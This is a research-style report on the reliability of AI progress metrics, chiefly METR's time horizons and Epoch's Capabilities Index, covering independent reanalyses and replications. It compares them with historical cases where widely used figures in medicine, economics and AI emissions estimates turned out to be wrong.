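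The sources overlap more in method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's approach as a form of item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. The ECI's formula belongs to the same family. Neither curve has a ceiling below 100% to account for broken tasks, so both can misjudge the strongest models. However, neither method has acceleration built in. The framework behind the ECI, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, does not rely on any assumption about how capabilities change over time.

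The trend analysis is weaker because Epoch tested a single bend in each dataset against a straight line, but not against smooth exponential growth. If progress on both scales had been speeding up gradually for years, both analyses could still have found a bend somewhere in the middle. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence that progress sped up than that something changed in 2024.

The 40% figure is also out of date. Epoch used METR's older horizons, which put GPT-5 at 137 minutes. The recent trend is steeper in version 1.1, so the same analysis would probably show a larger acceleration.

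The agreement supports some claims better than others. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply when a computer can check the answer. The two measures are useful evidence for each other on the claim that AI improved faster at such tasks, because their worst faults differ. METR's results depend heavily on uncertain human times for a few long tasks, while most ECI benchmarks involve no human times. On the claim that AI improved faster at everything, both measures have the same gap in tasks without checkable answers, and a third benchmark with checkable answers would do little to fill it. Epoch later found that progress sped up on three measures of programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML, which fits the narrower claim better.

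In a discussion of a METR critic's article on the AI news site Transformer, a reader pointed to METR's finding of similar trends in other fields. The critic replied that those other benchmarks shared METR's problems and that some had worse ones: annotators guessed many of the human completion times, the tasks were unrealistic, and AI companies trained heavily for them. The critic thinks METR's graph should not change anyone's mind at all about the speed of progress. That conclusion is too strong, because correlated errors reduce what the other benchmarks add but do not cancel the evidence in METR's own data. Still, the critic is right that several similar graphs are much weaker support than they appear to be.

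Training towards benchmarks causes more error than the formula for m suggests, because the formula assumes that errors average to zero. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a model's score as the sum of its true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. If developers train towards every popular benchmark, the bias is positive in all of them, and averaging the scores does not remove it.

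### The case for relying on a few sources

Concentration has advantages, most obviously comparability. If France and Japan both use the ECI, their officials can at least discuss the same number, whereas with separate indices they would first have to work out whether a disagreement was about the models or the scales.

Sharing a benchmark also makes better use of scarce expertise. Esposito and Zhang argue that the most informative benchmark tasks are those at the edge of what models can do, that only a few experts can write them, and that they become more expensive as models improve. They also expect private producers to invest too little, because most of the benefit goes to others. If five organisations each build their own benchmark, they compete for the same few experts and could all end up with mediocre ones.

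Suppose a budget can pay for one large study or five small ones, and that the variance of a study's random error is inversely proportional to its cost. If the large study has a variance of σ², each small one has a variance of 5σ², and the average of five independent small ones also has a variance of σ². Splitting the money therefore doesn't reduce the variance, and it increases it once each team has to pay for its own software and staff.

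The comparison changes if each team also makes a systematic error that more money does not reduce, for example because of how it chooses tasks. Let b² be the variance of that error and r its correlation between teams. The total variances are

one large study: σ² + b²
five small studies: σ² + b² × (1 + 4r)/5.

Splitting the money between teams removes 80% of the systematic part when r = 0, but only 16% when r = 0.8. Paying for more teams therefore makes sense when systematic errors are large and differ between teams.

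Accuracy can also matter more than independence. In one comparison by Hossain and colleagues, a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, while GPT, Claude and Grok together were equivalent to only 1.4. Yet the majority vote of the three strong models was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

Finally, a widely used dataset has more people looking for mistakes. Epoch AI changed its acceleration analysis after someone suggested a better way to fit the two lines. The change moved the start of the acceleration by only one day, but few people would have examined an obscure index so closely. The new version of the ECI drew a detailed critique within two weeks. But outsiders can check only what a producer publishes, and a good reputation may discourage them from checking at all. Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that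 the harm from monoculture can be hard to notice while it is happening.

Many of the known errors in AI evaluation data are systematic. Examples include tests that reject correct code, compute estimates that are too high, and a penalty that flattened METR's curves. A larger budget would not have removed these errors automatically. Several would probably recur in any similar project, so another producer using the same methods would add little independent evidence. It seems better to keep a few well-funded producers and pay for a smaller number of measurements that use different methods.

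### What evidence would decide between the two views

The most useful evidence would be the correlation between different producers' errors, which can be measured only where the true values become known. Training compute is a good candidate. Several groups could record estimates for the same twenty models before an auditor compared them with the developers' records. If the groups' errors were nearly independent, governments would have good reason to fund several of them. If all the groups overestimated compute for the same models, pressing developers for disclosure would be cheaper.

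One argument for relying on a few shared datasets is that their errors are corrected sooner. To test this, researchers could compare the time from publication to correction in much-used and little-used datasets, counting only errors of similar size and difficulty. They would have to search the little-used datasets themselves, because a dataset that nobody checks will appear to have no errors. If mistakes in popular datasets lasted just as long, relying on a few shared datasets would lose one of its main advantages.

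A third measure would best test the 2024 acceleration if it avoided the faults that the ECI and METR's horizon share. It would need unpublished tasks whose answers a computer cannot check, human graders who do not know which model produced which work, and models from both before and after 2024. A similar speed-up on those tasks would be strong evidence of a general acceleration. The test is possible only while the older models can still be run.

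## Has anyone independently checked the main figures?

Several outsiders have checked METR's calculations, and a few groups have measured time horizons using their own tasks. These groups found doubling times of roughly five to six months, close to some of METR's figures, but their horizons were as little as one-sixteenth as long as METR's. Outsiders have checked compute estimates and the ECI much less.

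### What each kind of check can find

A reanalysis is a new analysis of someone else's existing data. It takes the least effort of any check and reveals the least. A rerun puts AI models through the same tasks again. A replication measures the same quantity with newly collected data, which for a time horizon means new tasks and new measurements of how long people take to complete them. A developer can also give outsiders access to its internal records, which may contain the figure they had to estimate.

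| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Coding mistakes, poor statistical choices, intervals that are too narrow | Most errors in the data themselves |
| Rerun of the same tasks | Lucky results, selective reporting, faulty test set-ups | Broken tasks, wrong human times |
| Replication with new tasks | Broken tasks, wrong human times, contamination | Mistakes that both teams make |
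| Developer's records | The true value of anything the company recorded | Anything it did not record |

The developer's records are the best check on a training compute figure. They can't confirm a time horizon, because they don't show how long a person needs to complete METR's tasks. Replication is the strongest check on a time horizon.

A reanalysis cannot detect every error in the human times. In METR's curve, a model's chance of success depends only on β × (log h − log t), where h is its horizon, t is the human time and β is the slope. If every recorded human time were twice the true one, a model with a true horizon of three hours would get a horizon of six. The curve would fit exactly as well as it would with the correct times, so no test of the fit could reveal the mistake. The doubling time would still be right, because every horizon would be wrong by the same factor.

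An error that grows with task length can also be undetectable from the fit, but it changes the doubling time. Suppose a task with a true time of t minutes has a recorded time of t^γ. The fitted slope changes from β to β/γ and the fitted horizon from h to h^γ, and the fit is again identical. If γ is 0.9, a one-minute task is recorded correctly, but a 16-hour task is recorded as eight hours. If the measured doubling time were 131 days, the true one would be 118 days.

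It isn't clear whether METR's human times are too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long for an expert, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues they are too short for a typical person, because METR rewards speed and averages only the successful attempts. Both could be true, since an expert and a typical person need different amounts of time.

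### Reanalyses of METR's data

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Their curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a three-minute one.

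Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting their curves to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Their predictions were better than those from the best version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures they used. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, while the curves for the strongest models barely change.

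So equal jumps on METR's chart do not always represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the flat region, a small change in a model's success rate also changes its horizon a lot. This may partly explain why the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half when METR changed its tasks.

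The reanalysis also found that repeated attempts at a task add less information than they seem to. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also assume the human times are correct, although 29% are values supplied by experts rather than measured averages. Their work therefore cannot reveal the errors described above.

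ErnestScribbler posted a reanalysis on 29 November 2026 that focused on the human times. It carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time in several variations.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because people who failed would have needed longer to succeed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.3 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, the same error would shift a forecast by about five months.

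ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias and asked METR for the data to do so. If METR's more skilled people did the harder tasks, the times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks. In that case, γ is below 1 and the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one.

Other reanalyses disagree much more about the 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, published by Jonas Moss in February 2026, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. METR put one leading model's 80% horizon at 42 minutes. Moss's method gave about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 5 minutes for a task picked at random. METR staff replied that their own method was closer to the second definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected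 that his results differed from Moss's because Moss had included tasks whose human completion times were only estimates.

Moss also showed that the data are not enough to determine how horizons will grow, because four growth curves fitted past results about equally well. Three of them reach a 50% horizon of one month between November 2027 and September 2028 on average, while the fourth levels off and almost never reaches one month. Assuming exponential growth, the doubling time was about 4.3 months, which agrees with METR's estimate.

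Changing the definition of the horizon can alter the trend far more than changing the statistics. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's records of human failures to find the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR hired. For GPT-5, this was 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours at the time. The new measure doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. METR gives little weight to its human success rates because the people had weak incentives to finish long tasks. These calculations don't establish which definition is right for measuring progress towards human ability.

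### Replications with new tasks

METR's two versions do not count as replications of each other because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 individual attempts, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). *BRIDGE* (2026), a method for predicting human times from AI results, is not an independent check either, because it uses METR's original 170 tasks for calibration.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to a replication. It has its own set of cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and timed experts on more than a third of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data for the same success rate and roughly the same period. AISI's own estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months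 whichever single model was left out.

The agreement depends partly on when the estimates were made. In November 2025 AISI's estimate was eight months, nearly double the METR figure it later used for comparison. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted.

AISI has also tested models on software tasks. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the models completed hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier. On a METR-style curve, that rise implies a doubling time of at most 3.9 months with a slope of 0.6, or at most 6.6 months with a slope of 1. This supports rapid growth but is too imprecise to choose between METR's trends.

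Ten professional security experts took part in a cyber study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. METR's version 1.1 gives 6.4 and 2.9 months for the same periods. Over two years, doubling every 5.7 months gives 19-fold growth, while doubling every 2.9 months gives about 300-fold growth.

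The study's horizon lengths also differ from METR's. Its best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is almost four times as long.

Much of this gap may come from the limit on how many tokens the models could process. Lyptus allowed two million per task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary page, reports that a larger allowance raised one model's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A fixed limit can also make progress look slower, because it probably lowers the horizons of newer models more than those of older ones. In AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, recent models gained the most from extra tokens.

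The largest disagreement comes from an earlier and rougher cyber study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). It combined five existing benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months, but the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. METR's figure for o3 at the time was 94 minutes, about sixteen times as long. Many of the human completion times were estimates anchored to security competitions, for which the available figure was the first team's solving time. Peters later agreed that these times could be a significant reason for the low horizons, and also listed giving each model only one attempt as a limitation.

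*WeirdML time horizons*, which used a separate set of machine-learning tasks, likewise found a doubling time of about five months. Its author asked language models to predict how long people would take on the tasks. The only check, the author's own estimates for three tasks, suggested the predictions were much too high. The result is therefore some evidence about how fast time horizons are growing, but almost none about how long they are.

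Together, these studies make it unlikely that the rapid growth of horizons comes from a peculiarity of METR's tasks. But they mostly use METR's method and many cover the same AI models, so they provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. They also cover only computing tasks. METR found that human time was a poor guide to AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of office and other economically useful work, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes. In those fields, a model's 50% horizon is little help in predicting which tasks it can do.

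### Reruns of benchmark scores

Benchmarks are easier to rerun because no one has to time people again. In the best-known disagreement, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. The rerun showed that OpenAI's score was a poor guide to the product customers received, but not that the score was false. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems.

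This example and those in Stanford HAI's AI Index do not show the typical gap between developers' scores and independent ones, because people are more likely to report a surprising result than an expected one. To measure that gap, someone would have to choose models in advance and rerun the tests behind all of their developers' main claims.

The ECI also needs a check of whether a high score means that a model is useful. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This does not contradict the ranking, since the ECI does not measure models against employees. Epoch also ran this check of the index's meaning itself, so it is not an outside replication.

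### Why replications are rare

Most of METR's tasks are private, so outsiders cannot rerun them, and the public ones are too few and too unusual to replace the full suite. METR itself can use the private tasks only with providers that agree not to keep any data, which limits how it can test open models.

Old models also become unavailable. When METR measured the early part of its trend, OpenAI no longer offered GPT-3, so METR tested a similar model and used GPT-3's release date. METR also used a substitute for GPT-3.5, according to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. Both data points help determine the seven-month doubling time since 2019, and only someone with access to the original models can now measure them properly.

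Timing people on the tasks is probably the greatest expense. Going by METR's records, the people it hired would succeed at a 16-hour task about 22% of the time. Timing three successes would take about 14 attempts, and if each lasted 16 hours, one task would require about 220 hours of skilled work, or five and a half working weeks. Better pay might raise the success rate, and people who fail may give up early, but week-long tasks would still cost far more. AISI has only a few measured times for its six longest tasks, and METR has a similar shortage.

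METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model, even without collecting new human completion times. By September 2026 it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. AISI had tested GPT-5.5, but without a METR figure the two organisations' results for that model could not be compared.

Old tests also become less useful as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview passed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task partly because, without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The results are comparable over time but understate what the newest models can do.

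Outsiders can't repeat the checks that use company records because those records are confidential. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion particularly valuable.

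### The strongest check on each figure

| Figure | Strongest check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of individual models | Kaplan's statement about Anthropic's own models | Public estimates typically too high; no exact figures |
| Growth of training compute | Sevilla and colleagues' larger dataset | Doubling time of about 6 months instead of 3.4 |
| Benchmark scores | Reruns, including Epoch AI's test of o3 | About 10% on FrontierMath instead of over 25%; typical gap unknown |
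| ECI | Epoch AI's test on its own work, described by Hong | Top two models below the standard for employees; ranking itself not tested |
| 50% time horizon | Replications on cyber tasks by Lyptus and Peters | About 4 and 16 times shorter than METR's |
| 80% time horizon | Reanalyses by Moss and a statistician who works with METR | From about an eighth of METR's figure to double |
| Doubling time of the horizon | Replications on cyber tasks by AISI and Lyptus | 4.7 months against 4.2; 5.7 months against 2.9 |
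| Anthropic's pace of progress | METR's work with internal data | About 1.9 times the earlier pace; outsiders cannot repeat the analysis |

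## What happened elsewhere when widely used data turned out to be wrong?

Medicine and economics have a longer record than AI governance of what happens when a widely used figure is wrong. In five cases from those fields and one from AI, the correction took from two weeks to about fourteen years. Decisions changed fastest when the people making them had other evidence.

### Surgisphere and the paused trial

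On 22 May 2020 the medical journal The Lancet published a study of 96,032 COVID-19 patients in hospitals on six continents. In the study's data, patients who had taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against the virus, were about 30% more likely to die. The patient records came from Surgisphere, an American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, co-wrote the study.

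The World Health Organization (WHO) was testing hydroxychloroquine in a large international trial called Solidarity. WHO's *Rolling updates on coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) record that the trial's executive group met the day after the Lancet study came out and paused that part of the trial. Health Policy Watch's *The Lancet Retracts Hydroxychloroquine Paper* reports that WHO's Director-General referred to the study when explaining the pause. Britain's drug regulator asked for a pause in all hydroxychloroquine trials, and France halted its own and changed its treatment advice.

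Within a week, 146 researchers had signed an open letter to the study's authors and the journal. The letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson et al., 2020), listed ten problems, several of them found by comparing the study with public information. The study reported more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded. Surgisphere attributed the discrepancy to one Asian hospital that it had assigned to the wrong continent. The African data implied that hospitals with advanced electronic monitoring had treated nearly a quarter of the continent's cases and seen 40% of its deaths. The confidence intervals were also too narrow, and those for Australia would have required about twice as many deaths as the study reported.

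Desai's three co-authors arranged an independent review, but Surgisphere would not hand over the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. Two weeks after publication, the three retracted the paper, writing in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) that they could no longer vouch for the data. The same database was used in a New England Journal of Medicine paper on heart drugs, also retracted, and in an early preprint that made the antiparasitic drug ivermectin look remarkably effective.

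The WHO had resumed the hydroxychloroquine tests two days before the retraction, after the safety committee of its Solidarity trial reviewed the available data on deaths. It stopped them for good on 17 June, because Solidarity and a large British trial had both found that the drug did not reduce deaths. The faulty study interrupted the tests for eleven days and had no visible effect on the final decision. A health ministry with no trial of its own would have had much less evidence on which to base a decision.

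### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, which reduces the heart's need for oxygen. Doctors hoped that giving them around the time of an operation would prevent heart attacks. The most influential support came from DECREASE, a series of Dutch trials led by Don Poldermans. His team stopped the first trial early because patients on beta-blockers seemed much more likely to survive, and published the result in 1999.

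*Quantity Over Quality* describes how American health bodies soon turned this into policy. Several organisations made the use of beta-blockers a measure of hospital quality. In 2001 a report for a federal health agency ranked them second among practices for preventing deaths around surgery. The main American heart associations recommended them in 2007, based on retrospective analyses and two small trials, according to *Addressing the Global Burden of Trauma in Major Surgery*. A search of the literature up to October 2005 had already found no reduction in heart attacks or deaths. The European Society of Cardiology followed in 2009 with guidelines from a panel that Poldermans chaired.

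By then a much larger trial called POISE, with more than 8,000 patients, had found that beta-blockers prevented heart attacks but led to more strokes and deaths. Poldermans's employer, Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, dismissed him in 2011, and its inquiries found serious failings in his research. In 2014 Sonia Bouri and colleagues combined the results of several trials in a meta-analysis that excluded the DECREASE studies. They found that starting beta-blockers before surgery raised the risk of death by about 27%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 60%.

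Roughly four fifths of the patients in that analysis came from POISE, so it added little evidence independent of POISE. Critics of POISE objected that its doctors had given a high dose only hours before the operation, and suggested that a lower dose started earlier might be safer.

According to *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a review of many meta-analyses, treating 1,000 patients with beta-blockers would prevent about 14 heart attacks but cause about five deaths and three strokes, so the treatment would have seemed to work to anyone who looked only at heart attacks.

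The US agency's updated report withdrew the general endorsement in 2013, and the European society weakened its recommendation in 2014. Some researchers still see a benefit. *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival* found fewer deaths from every cause after hip fracture surgery among patients who took beta-blockers. Its authors suggest that the drugs protect frail patients from stress hormones. But the patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, and a lower death rate across all causes may just mean that those who took beta-blockers were already likelier to survive.

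### Public debt and growth

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on 20 rich countries. They reported that since the Second World War, these countries' economies had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of annual output (GDP), and had grown by about 3–4% a year when debt was lower. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated the average for the high-debt years as growth of 2.2%.

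The published figure was the average of seven countries' growth rates:

(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 ≈ −0.1.

The −7.9 is New Zealand's growth in 1951 alone, and it includes a small copying error. It counted as much in the average as Britain's 2.4, which covers 19 years of high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out four other years in which New Zealand had high debt. With all five years included, New Zealand's average is 2.6 and the seven-country average is 1.4.

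The most famous mistake was a spreadsheet formula that covered 15 rows instead of 20, leaving out five countries. On its own, this error only lowers the average from the correct 2.2% to 1.9%. Leaving out the years that Reinhart and Rogoff excluded has the same effect on its own, as does giving each country equal weight. These separate effects add up to 0.9 percentage points, but all three together lower the average by 2.2 points, so an auditor who tested the choices one at a time would have missed more than half of the combined effect.

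Weighting countries equally is not a mistake in the same sense. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, defends it as normal practice that stops one country's peculiarities from dominating. Herndon and colleagues weight every year equally, though they accept that Britain's 19 years may not warrant counting 19 times as much as one year elsewhere, because growth in one year is related to growth in the next. METR's weighting of task families is a compromise between the two approaches. Under it, 19 years would count √19, or about 4.4, times as much as one.

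In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) corrected the formula, restored some missing data and kept their weighting. Their new average for growth in countries with debt above 90% of GDP was 1.0% with their original source for New Zealand and 2.0% with a different historical series. Even after the correction, the choice of data for one small country changed the average by one percentage point. They had always preferred the median, which rose from 1.6% to 2.5% with the new series, only 0.4 points below the median for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP.

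The error lasted just over three years. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the result from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website, which did not show exactly which series, years and methods they had used. They sent him their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and he and his colleagues published their critique eleven days later. Someone could have found the mistake much sooner. Rogoff confirms that the economist Dean Baker asked Reinhart for the data in 2010 and got no reply, which Rogoff attributes to the insulting tone of the request.

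The two sides also disagree about how far governments had relied on the figure to justify austerity (spending cuts and tax rises to reduce debt). Herndon and colleagues point out that Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, cited only this paper as evidence on the effects of high debt in the budget plan that the House of Representatives passed in 2013. They add that Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, and the European Commission's top economic official, Olli Rehn, often cited Reinhart and Rogoff's work. Rogoff replies that the paper never mentions austerity, that he and Reinhart recommended writing off debt in the worst-hit European countries, and that other studies had also linked high debt to slower growth.

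The paper clearly influenced the debate, but its effect on budgets is harder to establish. Politicians who wanted to cut spending had other reasons, such as fear of rising borrowing costs, and would probably have cut it anyway. Neither side names a government that changed its budget after the correction.

### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Some governments changed their laws to move up the ranking. The Oakland Institute, which had campaigned against the ranking for years, blames it in *A Landmark Victory* for pushing countries to dismantle labour rights and environmental protections.

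In June 2020 people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, which affected the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The Bank's review later that year found that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th, and Azerbaijan 28th in the 2020 edition instead of 34th. Saudi Arabia's corrected rank was one place lower, and the Emirates' rank did not change.

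An outside law firm then reviewed some 80,000 documents. According to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, the firm found that the office of then-president Jim Yong Kim had pressed Bank staff to change the method in a way that would raise China's score. Kristalina Georgieva, then a senior Bank official and later head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role.

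The World Bank (2021) ended the Doing Business index on 16 September 2021, about four years after it published the altered Chinese data. A seven-place error for one country would hardly have justified this alone, but learning that managers could influence the scores gave readers reason to doubt every other country's scores too. Ending the index did not repeal any law that a government had passed to improve its rank.

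### Interest rates and the output gap

Figures can also mislead when nobody has made a mistake. The output gap is the percentage difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Economists can't observe what it could produce, so they estimate it and revise the estimate for years afterwards.

Central banks need the gap when they set interest rates. The best-known guide is the Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor:

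interest rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap,

with everything in percent. Suppose inflation is 6% and economists believe that output is 6% below its potential. The rule gives 7%. If they later conclude that output was only 1% below potential, the rule gives 9.5%, but the bank has already lent at the lower rate.

For *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, rebuilt the figures that the Fed's staff had when it made its decisions between 1987 and 1992. He applied the Taylor rule to them, and the recommended interest rates differed considerably from those based on revised data. Judging past decisions by today's figures can therefore make a central bank look careless when it was following a sensible rule with the figures it had.

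Orphanides argued that mistaken estimates of the economy's capacity help to explain the high inflation of the 1970s. In his account, productivity growth had slowed without anyone realising it, so officials overestimated how much the economy could produce and kept interest rates too low. Taylor disagreed, arguing that the official estimates had become politicised and that serious economists did not rely on them.

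Orphanides and Simon van Norden later found that revisions to estimates of the output gap were often as large as the gap itself. Most revisions came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at its latest point, before later data exist, rather than from corrections to the raw output figures. Estimates of the current pace of AI progress face the same difficulty because they depend on the newest models, so they are also likely to change as more models appear.

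### The emissions of one AI experiment

In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated the emissions from training several language models, in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Their largest estimate, about 626,000 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂ equivalent, was for a neural architecture search at Google, in which a program tries many model designs to find a good one. This was nearly five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel.

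In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the company's own information to correct the earlier estimate by Strubell and colleagues. They calculated 3.2 tonnes, so the earlier estimate was 88 times too high. Strubell and colleagues had assumed ordinary graphics chips in an average American data centre, while Google had used more efficient equipment, which accounts for a factor of almost five. They had also assumed that the search tested full-size models, when it used small ones, which accounts for a factor of nearly 19.

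The two errors multiply, as errors do in estimates of training compute. Both assumptions were understandable because Google had not published enough detail. The corrected figure is Google's account of its own emissions, and outsiders cannot fully check it, but Google explains the gap step by step.

Many readers also misunderstood what the number measured. MIT Technology Review reported it under a headline about the emissions of training "a single AI model". A developer may run a search once and use the resulting design many times, so the emissions from a search are a poor guide to those from training a typical model. Writers went on citing the five-car comparison after 2021, although the corrected figure is about a twentieth of one car's lifetime emissions.

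### What exposed the errors

| Case | Size of the correction | Time taken | What exposed the error | What happened to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere | A 30% rise in deaths became no usable result | 2 weeks | Public death counts, then a refused audit | The WHO lifted its pause after 11 days |
| Beta-blockers | From fewer deaths to about 27% more | 9 years to a large contrary trial, 14 to new US advice | A new trial and inquiries by the employer | US and European bodies changed their advice |
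| Debt and growth | −0.1% became 2.2%, or 1.0–2.0% in the authors' version | 3 years | The authors' working spreadsheet | No known change to a budget |
| Doing Business | China fell from 78th to 85th | 3 years to the Bank's review | Reports from inside the Bank | The index ended; laws passed because of it remained |
| Output gap | Often as large as the gap itself | Years | Records of the first estimates | Past interest rates could not be changed |
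| Architecture search | 284 tonnes became 3.2 | 2 years | The developer's own information | No known decision; the old figure is still cited |

Publishing data is not always enough to expose a mistake. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted country data in 2010, but Herndon needed the file that showed how they had turned those data into averages. In the Surgisphere case, nobody outside the company had the records, yet readers found contradictions within days because other sources reported the same quantities. Wise reports in *Data transparency* that Elizabeth Loder, the BMJ's head of research, attributed the papers' rapid retraction to the intense interest in them. This supports the argument that people check heavily used data sooner, although Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was also famous and its mistake took longer to find.

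Analysts with a reason to disagree were also useful. Herndon's co-authors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, opposed austerity, which may have made them more willing to pursue a student's doubts about a famous paper. Rogoff accuses them of leaving out results that weakened their case. Both can be true. Each side published its calculations, so readers could judge the dispute for themselves.

Researchers needed data from new patients to show that beta-blockers were dangerous, because reanalyzing the published trial data could not have shown this if those data were unreliable. Readers could not have discovered the pressure on the World Bank's staff from the rankings alone, because a seven-place change for China looked plausible.

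### Why decisions outlasted the figures

The WHO could reverse its decision quickly because it had planned the pause as temporary and had assigned a committee to review it. The American advice on beta-blockers had no such arrangement. Once organisations were judging hospitals by whether they gave the drugs, a doctor who had read about POISE still had a reason to prescribe them until somebody changed the measure. A compute threshold in a statute likewise stays in force until legislators amend it.

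Decisions also persist after a figure is corrected if they never depended much on it. If a government wanted to cut spending for other reasons, correcting an average from −0.1% to 2.2% removed one argument for the cuts but didn't change the policy. Poor communication of the correction doesn't explain the slow reaction.

Researchers also keep citing papers after they have been retracted. Micallef, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), in *Correction*, had to remove a sentence from their study of COVID-19 in Malta because it cited the Surgisphere paper, which The Lancet had retracted before their study appeared. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* examined 792 cited articles that had been retracted. About 78% received at least one citation after the retraction, and 30% received more after it than before. Articles retracted early had more time to collect later citations,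 which may explain part of this pattern.

### Where the comparison with AI data fails

In the medical cases, a large enough trial could settle the question by counting how many patients died. A time horizon can't be checked this way, because it depends on which tasks METR chooses and whom it pays to do them. The output gap is a closer parallel to a time horizon, since later estimates are better informed but never become a direct measurement. Training compute is easier to check, because the developer can often calculate the true figure from its records.

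AI models also change faster than medical treatments. Patients were still taking beta-blockers when the POISE results came out, nine years after the first DECREASE trial, so the new results could still save lives. A correction that took nine years would be almost useless for a model that its developer replaces within months, although it could still improve the long-run trend.

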